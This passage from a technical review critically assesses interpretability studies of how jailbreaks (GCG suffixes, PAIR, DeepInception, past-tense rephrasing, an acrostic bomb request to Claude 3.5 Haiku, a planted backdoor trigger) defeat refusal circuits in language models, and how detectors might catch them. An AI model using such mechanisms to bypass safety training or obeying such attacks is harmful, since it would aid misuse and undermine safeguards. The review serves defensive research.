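| Circuit removed (mask trained on one answer token) | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Circuit removed (mask trained on three answer tokens) | 0.80 | 0.48 |

A random first token already produced refusals in 30% of cases, so the circuit accounts for a gain of about 50 percentage points on one dataset and 20 on the other. If each rate comes from 50 prompts, the smaller gain is 10 refusals, from 14 to 24. The abstract describes the result as a reduction in attack success of up to 80%, which does not subtract the refusals produced by a random token.

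The random token is a useful control for disrupting the first word, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that removing the circuit just makes the next most likely opening appear. The masks were trained to preserve an answer beginning with "Sure", and in a safety-trained model the next most likely opening is often "I". Qi and colleagues showed that the opening strongly affects the rest of the reply. Forcing the reply to begin with "I" without removing any edges would test this explanation, and removing a random 5% of edges would test whether this particular circuit matters.

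The ablated model's outputs also suggest that the intervention was crude. The model almost always collapsed to the same output, often repeating tokens. Some of the published replies began to refuse and then broke down into fragments, and one just repeated "Sure". The team removed the circuit for only one token because removing it for the whole reply produced nonsense.

To see what the circuit responds to, Mehrbod and colleagues examined a much smaller version with 0.05% of the edges, or about 800. Its most important nodes responded strongly to tokens in the system message, the harmful request and the attack suffix. They read this as support for Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives explanation. However, a node can respond to all three parts of a prompt without computing a trade-off between them.

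The restored refusals are consistent with outweighing, because removing the push to comply would let an intact refusal signal determine the response. They don't rule out suppression, because the masks kept whichever edges helped produce agreement, and these could include edges through which the suffix lowers the refusal signal. Some edges might also draw attention away from the harmful request, which would be disconnection.

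### What a detector would need

Despite the paper's title, the experiment restores refusal and does not classify inputs. It does suggest a detector, which would work as follows:

1. Generate a reply normally.
2. Generate a second reply with the circuit removed for the first token.
3. Flag the prompt if the first reply complies and the second refuses.

On Mehrbod and colleagues' test prompts, such a detector would catch at most 80% of jailbreaks in one dataset and 48% in the other. Its false positive rate is unknown because they ran no tests on harmless prompts. Replies to many harmless requests also start with "Sure", and the model may use this circuit to agree to any request. If so, removing it could also make the model refuse ordinary requests.

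A proper test would include everyday requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmless requests followed by a meaningless suffix. The last group matters because the circuit comes entirely from GCG attacks, so the detector could be responding to strange text. The detector would also have to work on fluently written attacks, which the study did not cover.

### Separate heads for refusal and agreement

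*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) measures refusal and agreement separately. It developed from *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and covers seven attacks on five models: two sizes of Llama-2, two sizes of Vicuna-1.5, and Llama-3-8B.

The team first trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. They took 200 harmful prompts and had GPT-4 turn each into a harmless one on a similar topic, such as protecting personal information instead of stealing it. They used 70% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, and in Llama-2-7B their accuracy approached 99% from about layer 10. The safety score is the probability a probe assigns to "harmless", so a harmful prompt with a high score has been misclassified as harmless.

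To find the components that matter, the team converted the probe's direction into words, by checking which tokens' scores it would raise or lower most. In Llama-2-7B this gave "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" at the other. They then scored each component $c$ by how much its output $F_c(x)$ directly favours the refusing word:

$$\text{refusal score} = F_c(x) \cdot u_{\text{Sorry}} - F_c(x) \cdot u_{\text{Sure}}$$

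For each word, $u$ is the vector the model uses to compute that word's logit. If a head adds 3 to the logit of "Sorry" and 1 to the logit of "Sure", its refusal score is 2.

In Llama-2-7B, one attention head in layer 21 (the refusal head) contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 (the affirmation head) contributed most to answering harmless ones. Translated into words, the refusal head's outputs on harmful prompts were apologies. The affirmation head's outputs on harmless prompts were words like "Introduction" and "abstract", which look more like the start of a piece of work than like agreement. Among the feed-forward layers, layer 22 contributed most to affirmation.

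All these components are late in the network, partly because the score, like Huang and colleagues' score, ignores effects that pass through later heads. The result therefore doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues' finding that attacks suppress heads in the first few layers.

The table shows how strongly the two heads in Llama-2-7B responded to each attack. A value of 1 is the affirmation head's average response to harmless prompts, or the refusal head's average response to plain harmful requests.

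| Prompts | Affirmation head | Refusal head | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 | – |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 24% |
| PAIR (rewritten by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 30% |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten and placed inside a task) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 41% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 36% |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted, inside a coding task) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 37% |
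| AutoDAN (evolved scenarios) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 23% |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 26% |

He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens affirmation. Their own figures are more varied. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzz barely changed the affirmation head. Across all five models, the refusal head stayed above 0.85, the level the paper marks as strong activation, in 13 of the 35 combinations of model and attack. (The paper's text gives a refusal value of 0.9997 for DeepInception as an example of complete suppression, but this is evidently a misprint for the 0.0997 in its table.)

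GCG on Llama-2-7B is the clearest case of affirmation outweighing refusal. The team also translated the activations for one GCG prompt into words, layer by layer. Both "Sure" and "Sorry" were among the five most likely words, with "Sure" well ahead in the last few layers. The PAIR example, by contrast, showed only refusal words from the middle layers to the end, so the affirmation head's strong activity had evidently not outweighed refusal by the time the reply began.

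In Llama-3-8B, the refusal head averaged 0.56 on harmless prompts but less under some jailbreaks (0.11 under DeepInception, 0.35 under ReNeLLM and 0.43 under CodeChameleon). As with Yin and colleagues' compromised heads, values below the harmless average suggest suppression rather than just disconnection, although long and unusual prompts might lower them even without a harmful request.

These two heads explain only part of the outcome. In Llama-2-7B, the three attacks that clearly changed both heads were also the most successful. But in Vicuna-7B, CodeChameleon had the highest success rate, 68%, with the refusal head at full strength and the affirmation head at only 0.50. Huang and colleagues found that different attacks weaken different heads, so one refusal head can stay active while others weaken. He and colleagues did not remove or restore either head during an attack, so their evidence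 that the heads cause the outcome is indirect.

### Movement towards the harmless cluster

The safety scores show how an attack changes the model's overall state. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified prompts from ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception as harmless at every layer. They classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmless in the early layers but harmful by the end. The early results are less informative because the probes became accurate only around layer 10.

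The team then compared each prompt's safety score with the activation of the affirmation head minus that of the refusal head. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models, so attacks that shifted the heads more also tended to look more harmless. Part of this correlation follows from the method, because the team chose the heads using words taken from the probe's own direction, and a probe in the last layers reads activations that the heads have already contributed to.

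Some successful attacks did not fit the trend well. When the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway, the prompt looked more harmful than the shift in the two heads would predict. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active while the model wrote its apology, then became less active as the model moved on to the harmful answer. He and colleagues propose a monitor that checks both measures before the reply and again at every token, which could catch such cases. They have not measured the monitor's detection rate or false positives.

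### Why other studies find a surviving harm signal

The movement towards the harmless cluster seems to conflict with evidence that a harm signal survives many attacks. Much of the conflict arises because the probes, like the original refusal direction, come from a contrast that cannot separate harm from refusal. The words "Sure" and "Sorry" suggest that the probes mostly track refusal, which would fit what *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found at the end of the template. A successful jailbreak may land in the harmless cluster only because it looks like a prompt that the model is about to answer.

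Token position matters for the same reason. He et al. examine activations only at the last token, which comes after the attack text. A suffix doesn't change the activations at the request's own tokens, so these can still indicate that the request is harmful when those at the last token suggest the model will comply.

The studies also used different sets of attacks, but they agree fairly well on the attacks they share. Yin and colleagues measured the surviving activity in Llama-2-7B under attacks that included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot prompts. In the same model, the probes used by He and colleagues still recognised only AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful in the last layers. The three attacks that looked harmless throughout were not in Yin and colleagues' set.

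The choice of layer explains less, because DeepInception and the two similar attacks looked harmless in the middle layers too. But it affects how to interpret the surviving signal. Yin and colleagues' direction for Llama-3-8B comes from layer 12, about where Chua and colleagues found harm and refusal hardest to tell apart in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

Chua and colleagues and the study of individual heads both found that Llama models still had a refusal signal under PAIR. Their results agree less well for persona prompts. Chua and colleagues found a low refusal signal under DAN, but the refusal head in Llama-3-8B stayed at 0.83 under AutoDAN, whose prompts can use a similar persona. Explaining this difference would require measuring harm and refusal separately, at the same token positions, on the same successful attacks.

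### Changing the heads behind one attack

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) tested whether particular attention heads help one attack succeed. The attack rephrases a request in the past tense, so it sounds like a question about history. It worked on 42% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B.

The team found the heads with a refined version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient at 100 steps between the two values of an activation. Averaging addresses the weakness of simple gradients in the earlier example, where capping the refusal logit at 5 reduced a coordinate's attribution to zero. As that coordinate rises from 0 to its actual value of 4, the gradient is 2 until the coordinate reaches 2.5, where the logit hits its cap, and zero afterwards. The average gradient is therefore 1.25, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives the true effect of 5.

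Park and colleagues built one set of circuits from requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and another from requests that it refused in both. They kept the 11 heads that appeared only in the first set. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones helps exclude heads that merely respond to the past tense. Yin and colleagues' classification lacked this control.

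They then changed the heads in two ways. They either set the heads' output to zero or multiplied each number in it by a learned factor, chosen to make the model refuse the attacks. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole model to refuse while the factors were in place, then removed the factors. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The over-refusal column covers difficult harmless requests, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

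| Intervention | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| Set the 11 heads to zero | 29% | 34.7% | 65.2 |
| Scale the 11 heads | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3 |
| Scale 10 random heads | 25% | 43.3% | 67.4 |
| Scale the 11 heads, then fine-tune | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2 |
| Scale 10 random heads, then fine-tune | 5% | 89.0% | 68.2 |

Scaling the chosen heads reduced the attack's success rate to 13%, and adding fine-tuning reduced it to 8% at best. Scaling random heads cut the rate by 17 percentage points, more than half of the 29-point reduction from scaling the chosen ones, because the scaling factors are trained to produce refusals and can apparently do so through many different heads. Setting heads to zero is a cleaner causal test. Zeroing the chosen heads reduced success by 4 to 13 points in the four models studied, compared with 1 to 2 points for random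 heads. The chosen heads therefore contribute to the attack, but in Llama it still succeeded 29% of the time without them.

The full procedure also increased over-refusal. Llama refused about two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests, up from 28.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 70.5%, up from 12.9%. Llama also became more resistant to attacks that the procedure had not targeted, with GCG's success rate falling from 15% to 1%. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from a general increase in refusals rather than a precise repair. Training and testing also used reworded versions of the same 100 harmful requests, so the 8% figure may be too optimistic for new requests.

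Park and colleagues suggest that the attack bypasses refusal because some heads mark the request as a historical question, so refusal doesn't activate even though the model still represents the request as harmful. A probe on one of the 11 heads distinguished past from present tense with 76.6% accuracy. But they did not measure a harm signal during the attack. The past tense might instead make the request register as less harmful, or the heads might push directly towards an answer. Setting the heads to zero would restore some refusals under either of these explanations too.

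### Whether different searches find the same circuit

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, used learned masks to find a circuit for refusal instead of compliance. Their masks switch each component fully on or off during training, so no intermediate values need rounding afterwards. Removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.8% to 96.9%. The circuit they found depended on which units they searched. When they searched only neurons, removing 0.32% of them raised the share to 96.1%, but when they searched only heads, removing 8.89% raised it to just 60.2%. The same method can therefore find different circuits in one model, and searching only whole heads may miss much of the mechanism.

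In the same study, Yu and colleagues trained a version of Llama to answer harmful requests whenever a short trigger appeared in the prompt. Removing the 0.13% of its neurons that a mask identified cut the trigger's success rate from 90.6% to 5.5%, with little effect on other abilities. Masks can evidently find a circuit for compliance when training has planted one, but a jailbreak prompt has to use components the model already has, and these may be much more spread out.

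Park and colleagues compared the methods more directly by running Zhou and colleagues' search for safety-related heads on Llama-3.1-8B. The heads it found often matched those in the circuits of both successful and failed attacks, but they less often matched the heads specific to successful past-tense attacks. The circuits also varied by attack. Besides the 11 heads for past-tense requests, the team found four for GCG and two for an attack that translates requests into formal logic. Only one head, in layer 0, appeared in more than one list.

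## Comparing attribution graphs with and without an attack

Unlike the circuits described so far, which summarise many prompts, an attribution graph traces how the features active on a single prompt led to one output token. Comparing the graph of a jailbroken prompt with a graph made without the attack could show where the attack changed the computation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used these graphs to explain one jailbreak in unusual detail. Another team published a more systematic comparison in 2026 and concluded that successful attacks bypass safety features that stay active, but their experiments do not establish this.

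### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph in five steps:

1. They train a transcoder to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones.
2. They run the model on a prompt and record which features are active. Because the transcoder is imperfect, they add error nodes, which make up the difference between its output and the model's real activations.
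3. They freeze the attention weights, and the rescaling between layers, at their values for this prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear.
4. They calculate an edge weight for each pair of connected nodes. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens.
5. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

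An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of the target's input with respect to that activation, and $h_t$ is the target's total input. This is the usual product of gradient and activation, but freezing the attention weights makes it exact within the graph.

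Suppose a feature for "making a bomb" activates when its input exceeds 2.5. A "bomb" feature with activation 4 and gradient 0.5 contributes 2.0, a "make" feature with activation 2 and gradient 0.5 contributes 1.0, and an error node contributes 0.2. The total is 3.2, so the "making a bomb" feature activates. Without the "make" feature, the total would be 2.2 and the "making a bomb" feature would stay inactive.

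Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, but loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand.

With attention frozen, an attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to those tokens. If an attack draws attention away from the request, the graph may show weak edges from the request without showing why they are weak. Graphs also leave out inactive features, but a researcher may need to explain why a refusal feature was inactive.

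Error nodes also have no inputs, so researchers can't trace influence back through them. When a model refused a scrambled-text request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal to its origin because almost every node over the scrambled words was an error node. Attacks written in unusual text are probably among the hardest to study this way.

### A jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages

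Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They started with a plain request for instructions on making a bomb. Features for "bomb" combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activated features for dangerous requests, which then activated features for harmful requests and refusals. Those last features made the model more likely to begin its response with "I", as most of its refusals do.

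The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in a phrase. It told the model to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spelled, without reasoning first. The model wrote the word, gave a sentence of instructions, and then refused to continue.

In the first stage, the model had not detected the harm. In the graph for the hidden word, separate features extracted letters and promoted parts of the output, but no feature represented the whole word. The model did not internally represent a bomb until it had written "bomb".

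Writing the word was still not enough to make the model refuse. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active at that token, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had identified the topic without combining it with the instruction to make something. To test this, they activated a "make a bomb" feature at that token, at ten times the level it later reached naturally. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening more general "bomb" features never raised the probability of refusal above 6%.

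At this stage, therefore, the model fails to register the harm. The intervention is also evidence against a broken link between harm and refusal, because the model refused once the team supplied the missing feature, although they had to make it unnaturally strong.

The second stage began when the model wrote "To make a bomb". The features for making a bomb then rose to about 80% of their level on the plain request, but the model had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal. Once it began listing ingredients, it almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause. At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests and for new sentences together promoted the word "However", which introduced the refusal. The jailbreak was somewhat more effective when the reply contained no punctuation.

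This stage fits most naturally under outweighing, because the model had detected the harm but its tendency to finish a grammatical sentence was stronger than its tendency to refuse. Kwon's explanation of forced opening words also relies on a model's ordinary tendency to continue text.

The evidence for outweighing is weaker than the evidence for the first stage. The team grouped features for harmful requests with features for refusals, so the graph does not cleanly separate the two signals. When they set the new-sentence features to zero with attention frozen, the model mostly refused directly, but when attention could change, it kept complying. The new-sentence features therefore seem to work largely through attention, which the graph does not explain. A sentence break might restore a connection between harm and refusal that was missing in the middle of the sentence. If so, the second stage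 would be disconnection rather than outweighing.

The team chose this example partly because it worked well, and they report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, it shows that one attack can defeat refusal in different ways at different tokens. A detector that checked only the prompt for a harm signal would probably have missed the attack, while one that checked each token of the reply could have caught it within a few words.

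### Measuring the difference between two graphs

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares graphs numerically instead of interpreting each one by hand. It uses Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless prompt and an attack. In one pair, the harmless prompt is about cooking techniques, and the attack moves from cooking to chemistry and then to explosives. Other attacks use personas or commands to ignore the model's instructions.

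The team trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for each layer and calculated edge weights from gradients and activations. They then matched each feature in the harmless prompt's graph with the most similar feature in the attack's graph, discarding matches with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This gave them four measures:

- **Graph deviation** is the share of features in the two graphs that have no match.
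- **Suppression** is the number of features active on the harmless prompt that fall below half their strength under attack.
- **Emergence** is the number of features active under attack that have no match in the harmless prompt's graph.
- **Path rerouting** is the average relative change in the 20 strongest paths through the harmless prompt's graph.

The strength of a path $p$ is the product of its edge weights. With $x$ for the harmless prompt and $\tilde{x}$ for the attack:

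$$A(p;x) = \prod_r w_r(x), \qquad R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde{x}) - A(p;x)|}{A(p;x) + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a path has weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 on the harmless prompt, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 under attack. Its strength falls from 0.10 to 0.02, so its rerouting score is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8.

This measure records how much the old paths changed, in either direction, but despite its name it does not identify a new route. If the path in the example strengthened from 0.10 to 0.18, its score would also be 0.8. A path that vanished would score 1, so a path can score higher only if it more than doubles in strength or changes sign. Three of the four successful attacks had average scores above 1, so in those attacks at least some of the harmless prompt's main paths must have become much stronger or reversed their effect. This does not fit a simple picture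 in which computation moves from one route to another.

### Results from 30 pairs

Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. The table shows how each measure correlated with success in the main analysis, which covered layers 0 to 5 of the model's 32, and in a later analysis of layers 0 to 15.

| Measure | Correlation, layers 0–5 | Correlation, layers 0–15 | p-value, layers 0–5 | p-value, layers 0–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
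| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.258 |
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | −0.119 | 0.264 | 0.532 |
| Emergence | 0.163 | −0.111 | 0.389 | 0.561 |
| Suppression | −0.127 | −0.180 | 0.503 | 0.341 |

All four successes came from the 11 attacks that drifted from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Within this group, the successful attacks had rerouting scores of 0.88 to 1.49 and the failed ones had scores of 0.12 to 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 separated them. If the scores were unrelated to the outcome, there would be a 1 in 330 chance of the four successes having the four highest scores. However, the team chose both the threshold and the group after seeing the results. Their keyword rules had originally put one of the successful attacks in another category.

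The model refused the other 19 attacks, but a detector with a threshold of 0.8 would have mistaken at least one of them for a successful attack. The published averages imply that these 19 attacks had a mean rerouting score of about 0.63 and a standard deviation of about 0.47. With scores this spread out and none below 0, at least one must have exceeded 0.9.

The labels for success are also uncertain because Wagle and colleagues generated only ten tokens of each reply. Two replies they counted as successes began "As a responsible and ethical AI language" and "As an engineering consultant, I must point". Both openings could lead to a refusal, although they report that the replies went on to technical content. There were so few successes that counting the first of these replies as a refusal would lower the correlation from 0.461 to about 0.32, with a p-value of about 0.09.

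Some failures are also of little use for understanding jailbreaks. In one pair, the harmless prompt was a question about photosynthesis, and the attack was an instruction to ignore training and comply with all requests, but it included no harmful request.

Extending the graphs to layer 15 more than halved the correlation. The rerouting scores from the two analyses were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.059 across the same 30 pairs. Wagle and colleagues attribute this to poor transcoders in layers 3 and 5 to 10, and maintain that the result from layers 0 to 5 stands. But the main analysis included their two worst transcoders, for layers 3 and 5, which captured only 21% and 44% of the variation in their layers' outputs.

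### Whether attacks route round intact safety features

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful attacks leave safety features active but change the pathways so that these features no longer affect the output, which would be a form of disconnection. Their experiments don't show this, because they don't identify features that cause the model to refuse the plain request, find the same features active during the attack, or show that those features no longer influence the output.

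The main problem is the baseline. A question about cooking would not be expected to activate safety features, and an attack can't suppress features that are already inactive. The suppression score was zero in 23 of the 30 pairs, so the lack of correlation between suppression and success provides almost no evidence about whether attacks suppress safety features.

The measure also counts every feature that weakens, whatever its function. For a pair that began with a cake recipe, the team concluded that the suppressed features probably related to recipes, not safety. The attacks differ from the harmless prompts in topic, harmfulness and wording, so any of these could explain the differences between the graphs.

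The graphs' edges link features only at the same token position in consecutive layers, so the graphs also cannot show attention heads carrying information from the request to the start of the reply. If an attack disconnected a harm signal from refusal, much of the change would probably occur in those heads. The main analysis also stops at layer 5, well before the middle layers where several studies of Llama models found strong refusal signals.

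To test causation, the team set to zero the three emergent features whose activation had risen most in each of the four successful attacks. None of these interventions restored refusal. The team suggests that attacks spread their effects over many redundant features, and notes that the three features accounted for only about 15% of the total emergent activation.

Redundancy among emergent features cannot explain every failure. One successful attack had only three emergent features, so the intervention presumably removed all of them, and the model still did not refuse. The features may have had little influence on the reply, since the team chose them by activation instead of by their measured effect. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that emergent features caused these jailbreaks, and it did not test whether changed paths caused them.

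A larger test was inconclusive. The team ran the analysis on 500 further pairs, in which the harmless prompt and the attack had unrelated topics. The model complied with 42 of the attacks, but every pair had a rerouting score of zero. The two graphs in each pair had almost no matching features, so they shared no paths to compare, and the software returned zero. Because an unchanged computation also scores zero, the score could not distinguish the largest possible change from none. Wagle and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limit of the measure and not evidence about how attacks work.

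The abstract overstates the paper's results. It describes results from multiple open models, but all the jailbreak tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat. It also states that targeted interventions made the model more robust, although all four failed. It lists interventions on paths and larger subgraphs too, but the paper reports no such experiments.

Some separate evidence suggests that information about harm remains in the model's activations during a successful jailbreak. When Wagle and colleagues projected activations from 150 prompts of each kind onto two dimensions, successful jailbreaks overlapped with plain harmful requests by layer 15. The overlap shows that the activations were somewhat similar, but not that the model used information about harm to judge the request.

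Graphs of individual attacks show something similar. *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs*, from the AI security group Zenity Labs, examines a successful jailbreak of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and reports features related to security and illegal activity. The prompt was a conversation in which the harmful request and a refusal came before the attack. As with a suffix, the attack could not change the activations at those earlier tokens, so such features would be expected there. They could help a monitor identify the topic, but they do not show how the attack defeated refusal.

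### Designing a better comparison

A better study would compare a request that the model refuses with the same request inside a successful attack. It would also include a failed version of the attack, to separate the effects of success from those of the wording, and a harmless request in the same wrapper, to show what the wrapper does by itself. All four graphs should explain the same output, such as the difference between the scores for a refusing word and a complying word. Otherwise, the graphs may differ only because one explains the word "I" and another explains the word "Sure".

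Zenity Labs' *Appendix* gives a small example of this approach. Two requests for a phishing email differed only in a few words about the answer's format, but a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused one and answered the other. The researcher traced the difference between the model's scores for "Certainly" and "I" as the first word of its answer. On the refused prompt, reversing the sign of one feature that promoted "I" cut the probability of "I" from 91.8% to 6.2% and made "Certainly" the most likely first word.

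Reversing the features for lists and bullet points, which the extra words had activated, did not make the model refuse the answered prompt, so the test did not support the obvious explanation for the difference between the prompts. Removing features one at a time can mislead, because reversing either of two other features in the refused prompt did not change the outcome, but reversing both made the model comply.

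Researchers also need to know how much graphs differ when no attack is present, which they could measure by comparing graphs for harmless rewordings of the same request. They need to check the quality of the graphs too, since a path may disappear only because the transcoder no longer describes the model well.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) demonstrates this problem with models in which researchers had edited a single fact. They kept the original transcoder and measured the replacement score, the share of influence that travels from the input to the output through features instead of error nodes. The score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on prompts about neighbouring facts, so the researchers could attribute the fall to the edit. A jailbreak prompt might lower the score in the same way if its text is unlike the transcoder's training data.

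Causal tests also need controls. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) selected 3,000 edges that contributed to a refusal signal and tested them on 64 harmful prompts not used in the selection. Removing these edges cut the refusal rate from 93.8% to 20.3% and the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7. Removing each of three matched sets of random edges left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70. Restoring the refusal signal at one layer recovered 94% of the loss. The study did not analyse jailbreaks, but the same controls would show whether edges that change during an attack affect refusal more than random edges do. Patching values from the refused request into the attacked one would test more directly what the attack changed.

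Finally, the study would need far more than four successful attacks, with enough of each type to set a threshold on some and test it on others. In a review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts. A pattern in one graph may therefore not recur in another, even for the same type of attack.

### The cost of a live detector

A service would need a transcoder for its model before it could check prompts with attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 hours on a single H100 processor for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. A transcoder is trained once for each model, but developers would probably have to check or retrain it whenever they changed the model.

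Each prompt then needs its own calculation, which works backwards from every active feature. With roughly 100 active features per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have about 100,000 features to trace. Tracing only the most influential ones avoids much of this computation, but a probe still needs far less because it uses activations that the model has already computed.

Wagle and colleagues processed their 500 extra pairs in 22.8 minutes, or under three seconds per pair. Their graphs took relatively little compute because they used small transcoders and had no edges between tokens. A live version would also need a harmless prompt to compare with each incoming one, which users do not supply. If the comparison prompt is on an unrelated topic, the score can be zero, as the 500 zero scores show.

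A person need not interpret every graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group related features. In a test on two-step questions about capital cities, the method found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also annotated 1,000 graphs and used another language model to pick out interesting ones for human review. They did not test whether this process could recognise jailbreaks.

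A classifier could use the structure of the graph without interpreting it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained one to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B. Its inputs included the number of active features, their influence on the output and the density of connections. On arithmetic problems, its AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative and 0.54 for probes on the model's average activations. Graph structure can evidently contain information that simple probes miss.

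The classifier still wrongly flagged 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in a set of school mathematics problems when its threshold was set to catch 95% of mistakes. The patterns that indicated a mistake also differed between types of problem, so a jailbreak classifier trained on one kind of attack might not recognise another. Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally intensive for routine checking. For now, operators could more realistically screen prompts with a detector that needs little computation and build graphs only for the few that need investigation.

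## Finding the smallest internal change that restores refusal

An attribution graph is meant to describe everything that contributed to a reply. Kumar and Ahuja look more narrowly for a few changes inside the model that would be enough to make it refuse one successful attack. They object to explanations that treat all jailbreaks as weakening the same concept, such as the reduced perception of harm that *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* also supports studying attacks separately. Its probes, trained on 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods, predicted success well for attacks like those in their training data, but how well they transferred to other attacks depended on the attack family.

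### How the search works

Kumar and Ahuja call their method LOCA, for "local, causal" explanations. It needs a successful jailbreak and the plain request that the model refuses. The candidate changes are features from a sparse autoencoder at one layer. The search runs as follows:

1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request.
2. For every token and feature, estimate the effect of giving the feature its value from the plain request.
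3. Make the change with the best estimated effect.
4. Recalculate the estimates with that change in place, and repeat until the model refuses.

The effect in step 2 is a reduction in the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the first word of its reply to the two prompts. This measure is zero when the predictions are identical. For a jailbreak activation $h_j$, its counterpart $h_o$ from the plain request, and a feature with unit direction $v$, the change is:

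$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j + \big(v \cdot (h_o - h_j)\big)\, v$$

Suppose $h_j$ = (1, 3), $h_o$ = (8, 4) and $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The components of $h_j$ and $h_o$ along $v$ are 3 and 8, so the patch adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to $h_j$ and gives (4, 7). The patched activation has a component of 8 along $v$, and its component perpendicular to $v$ is the same as in the jailbreak. If, by the gradient's estimate, the divergence falls by 0.3 per unit along $v$, the estimated reduction is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

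Step 4 matters because changes can overlap. Suppose a second change has an estimated reduction of 1.2 but works through the same later component as the first. Once the first change is made, the second might add a reduction of only 0.1, so a third change that adds 0.8 would be a better choice. A method that ranked all the changes only once, at the start, would still pick the second.

The formula also limits what LOCA can find for a suffix attack. A suffix leaves the activations at the request's own tokens unchanged, so $h_o - h_j$ is zero there. Any explanation must therefore involve the suffix or the template tokens after it.

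### Results on 50 jailbreaks

Kumar and Ahuja tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models on randomly sampled pairs of plain and jailbroken requests, with 50 pairs in the main comparison and up to 20 changes allowed per jailbreak. To produce a refusal, LOCA needed an average of six to eight changes in the early layers of Llama, and 12 to 16 in Gemma. The paper's headline figure of six is therefore at the favourable end of these results. LOCA restored refusal in every case by layer 7 in Llama and layer 17 in Gemma, but success on all 50 pairs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

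Later layers needed fewer changes, as expected, because their activations already include the results of earlier layers. The team used the first word of each reply to judge whether the model had refused, a method that is unreliable for some attacks.

The paper contrasts these few changes with steering along the refusal direction, which researchers apply at every token of a prompt, often 50 to 200 tokens. But the refusal direction is the same for all prompts, while LOCA runs a new search for each one and has many candidates to choose from, which makes a short explanation easier to find. In the paper's main example, the prompt has more than 670 tokens and the autoencoder has more than 125,000 features, so there are over 80 million possible changes at one layer.

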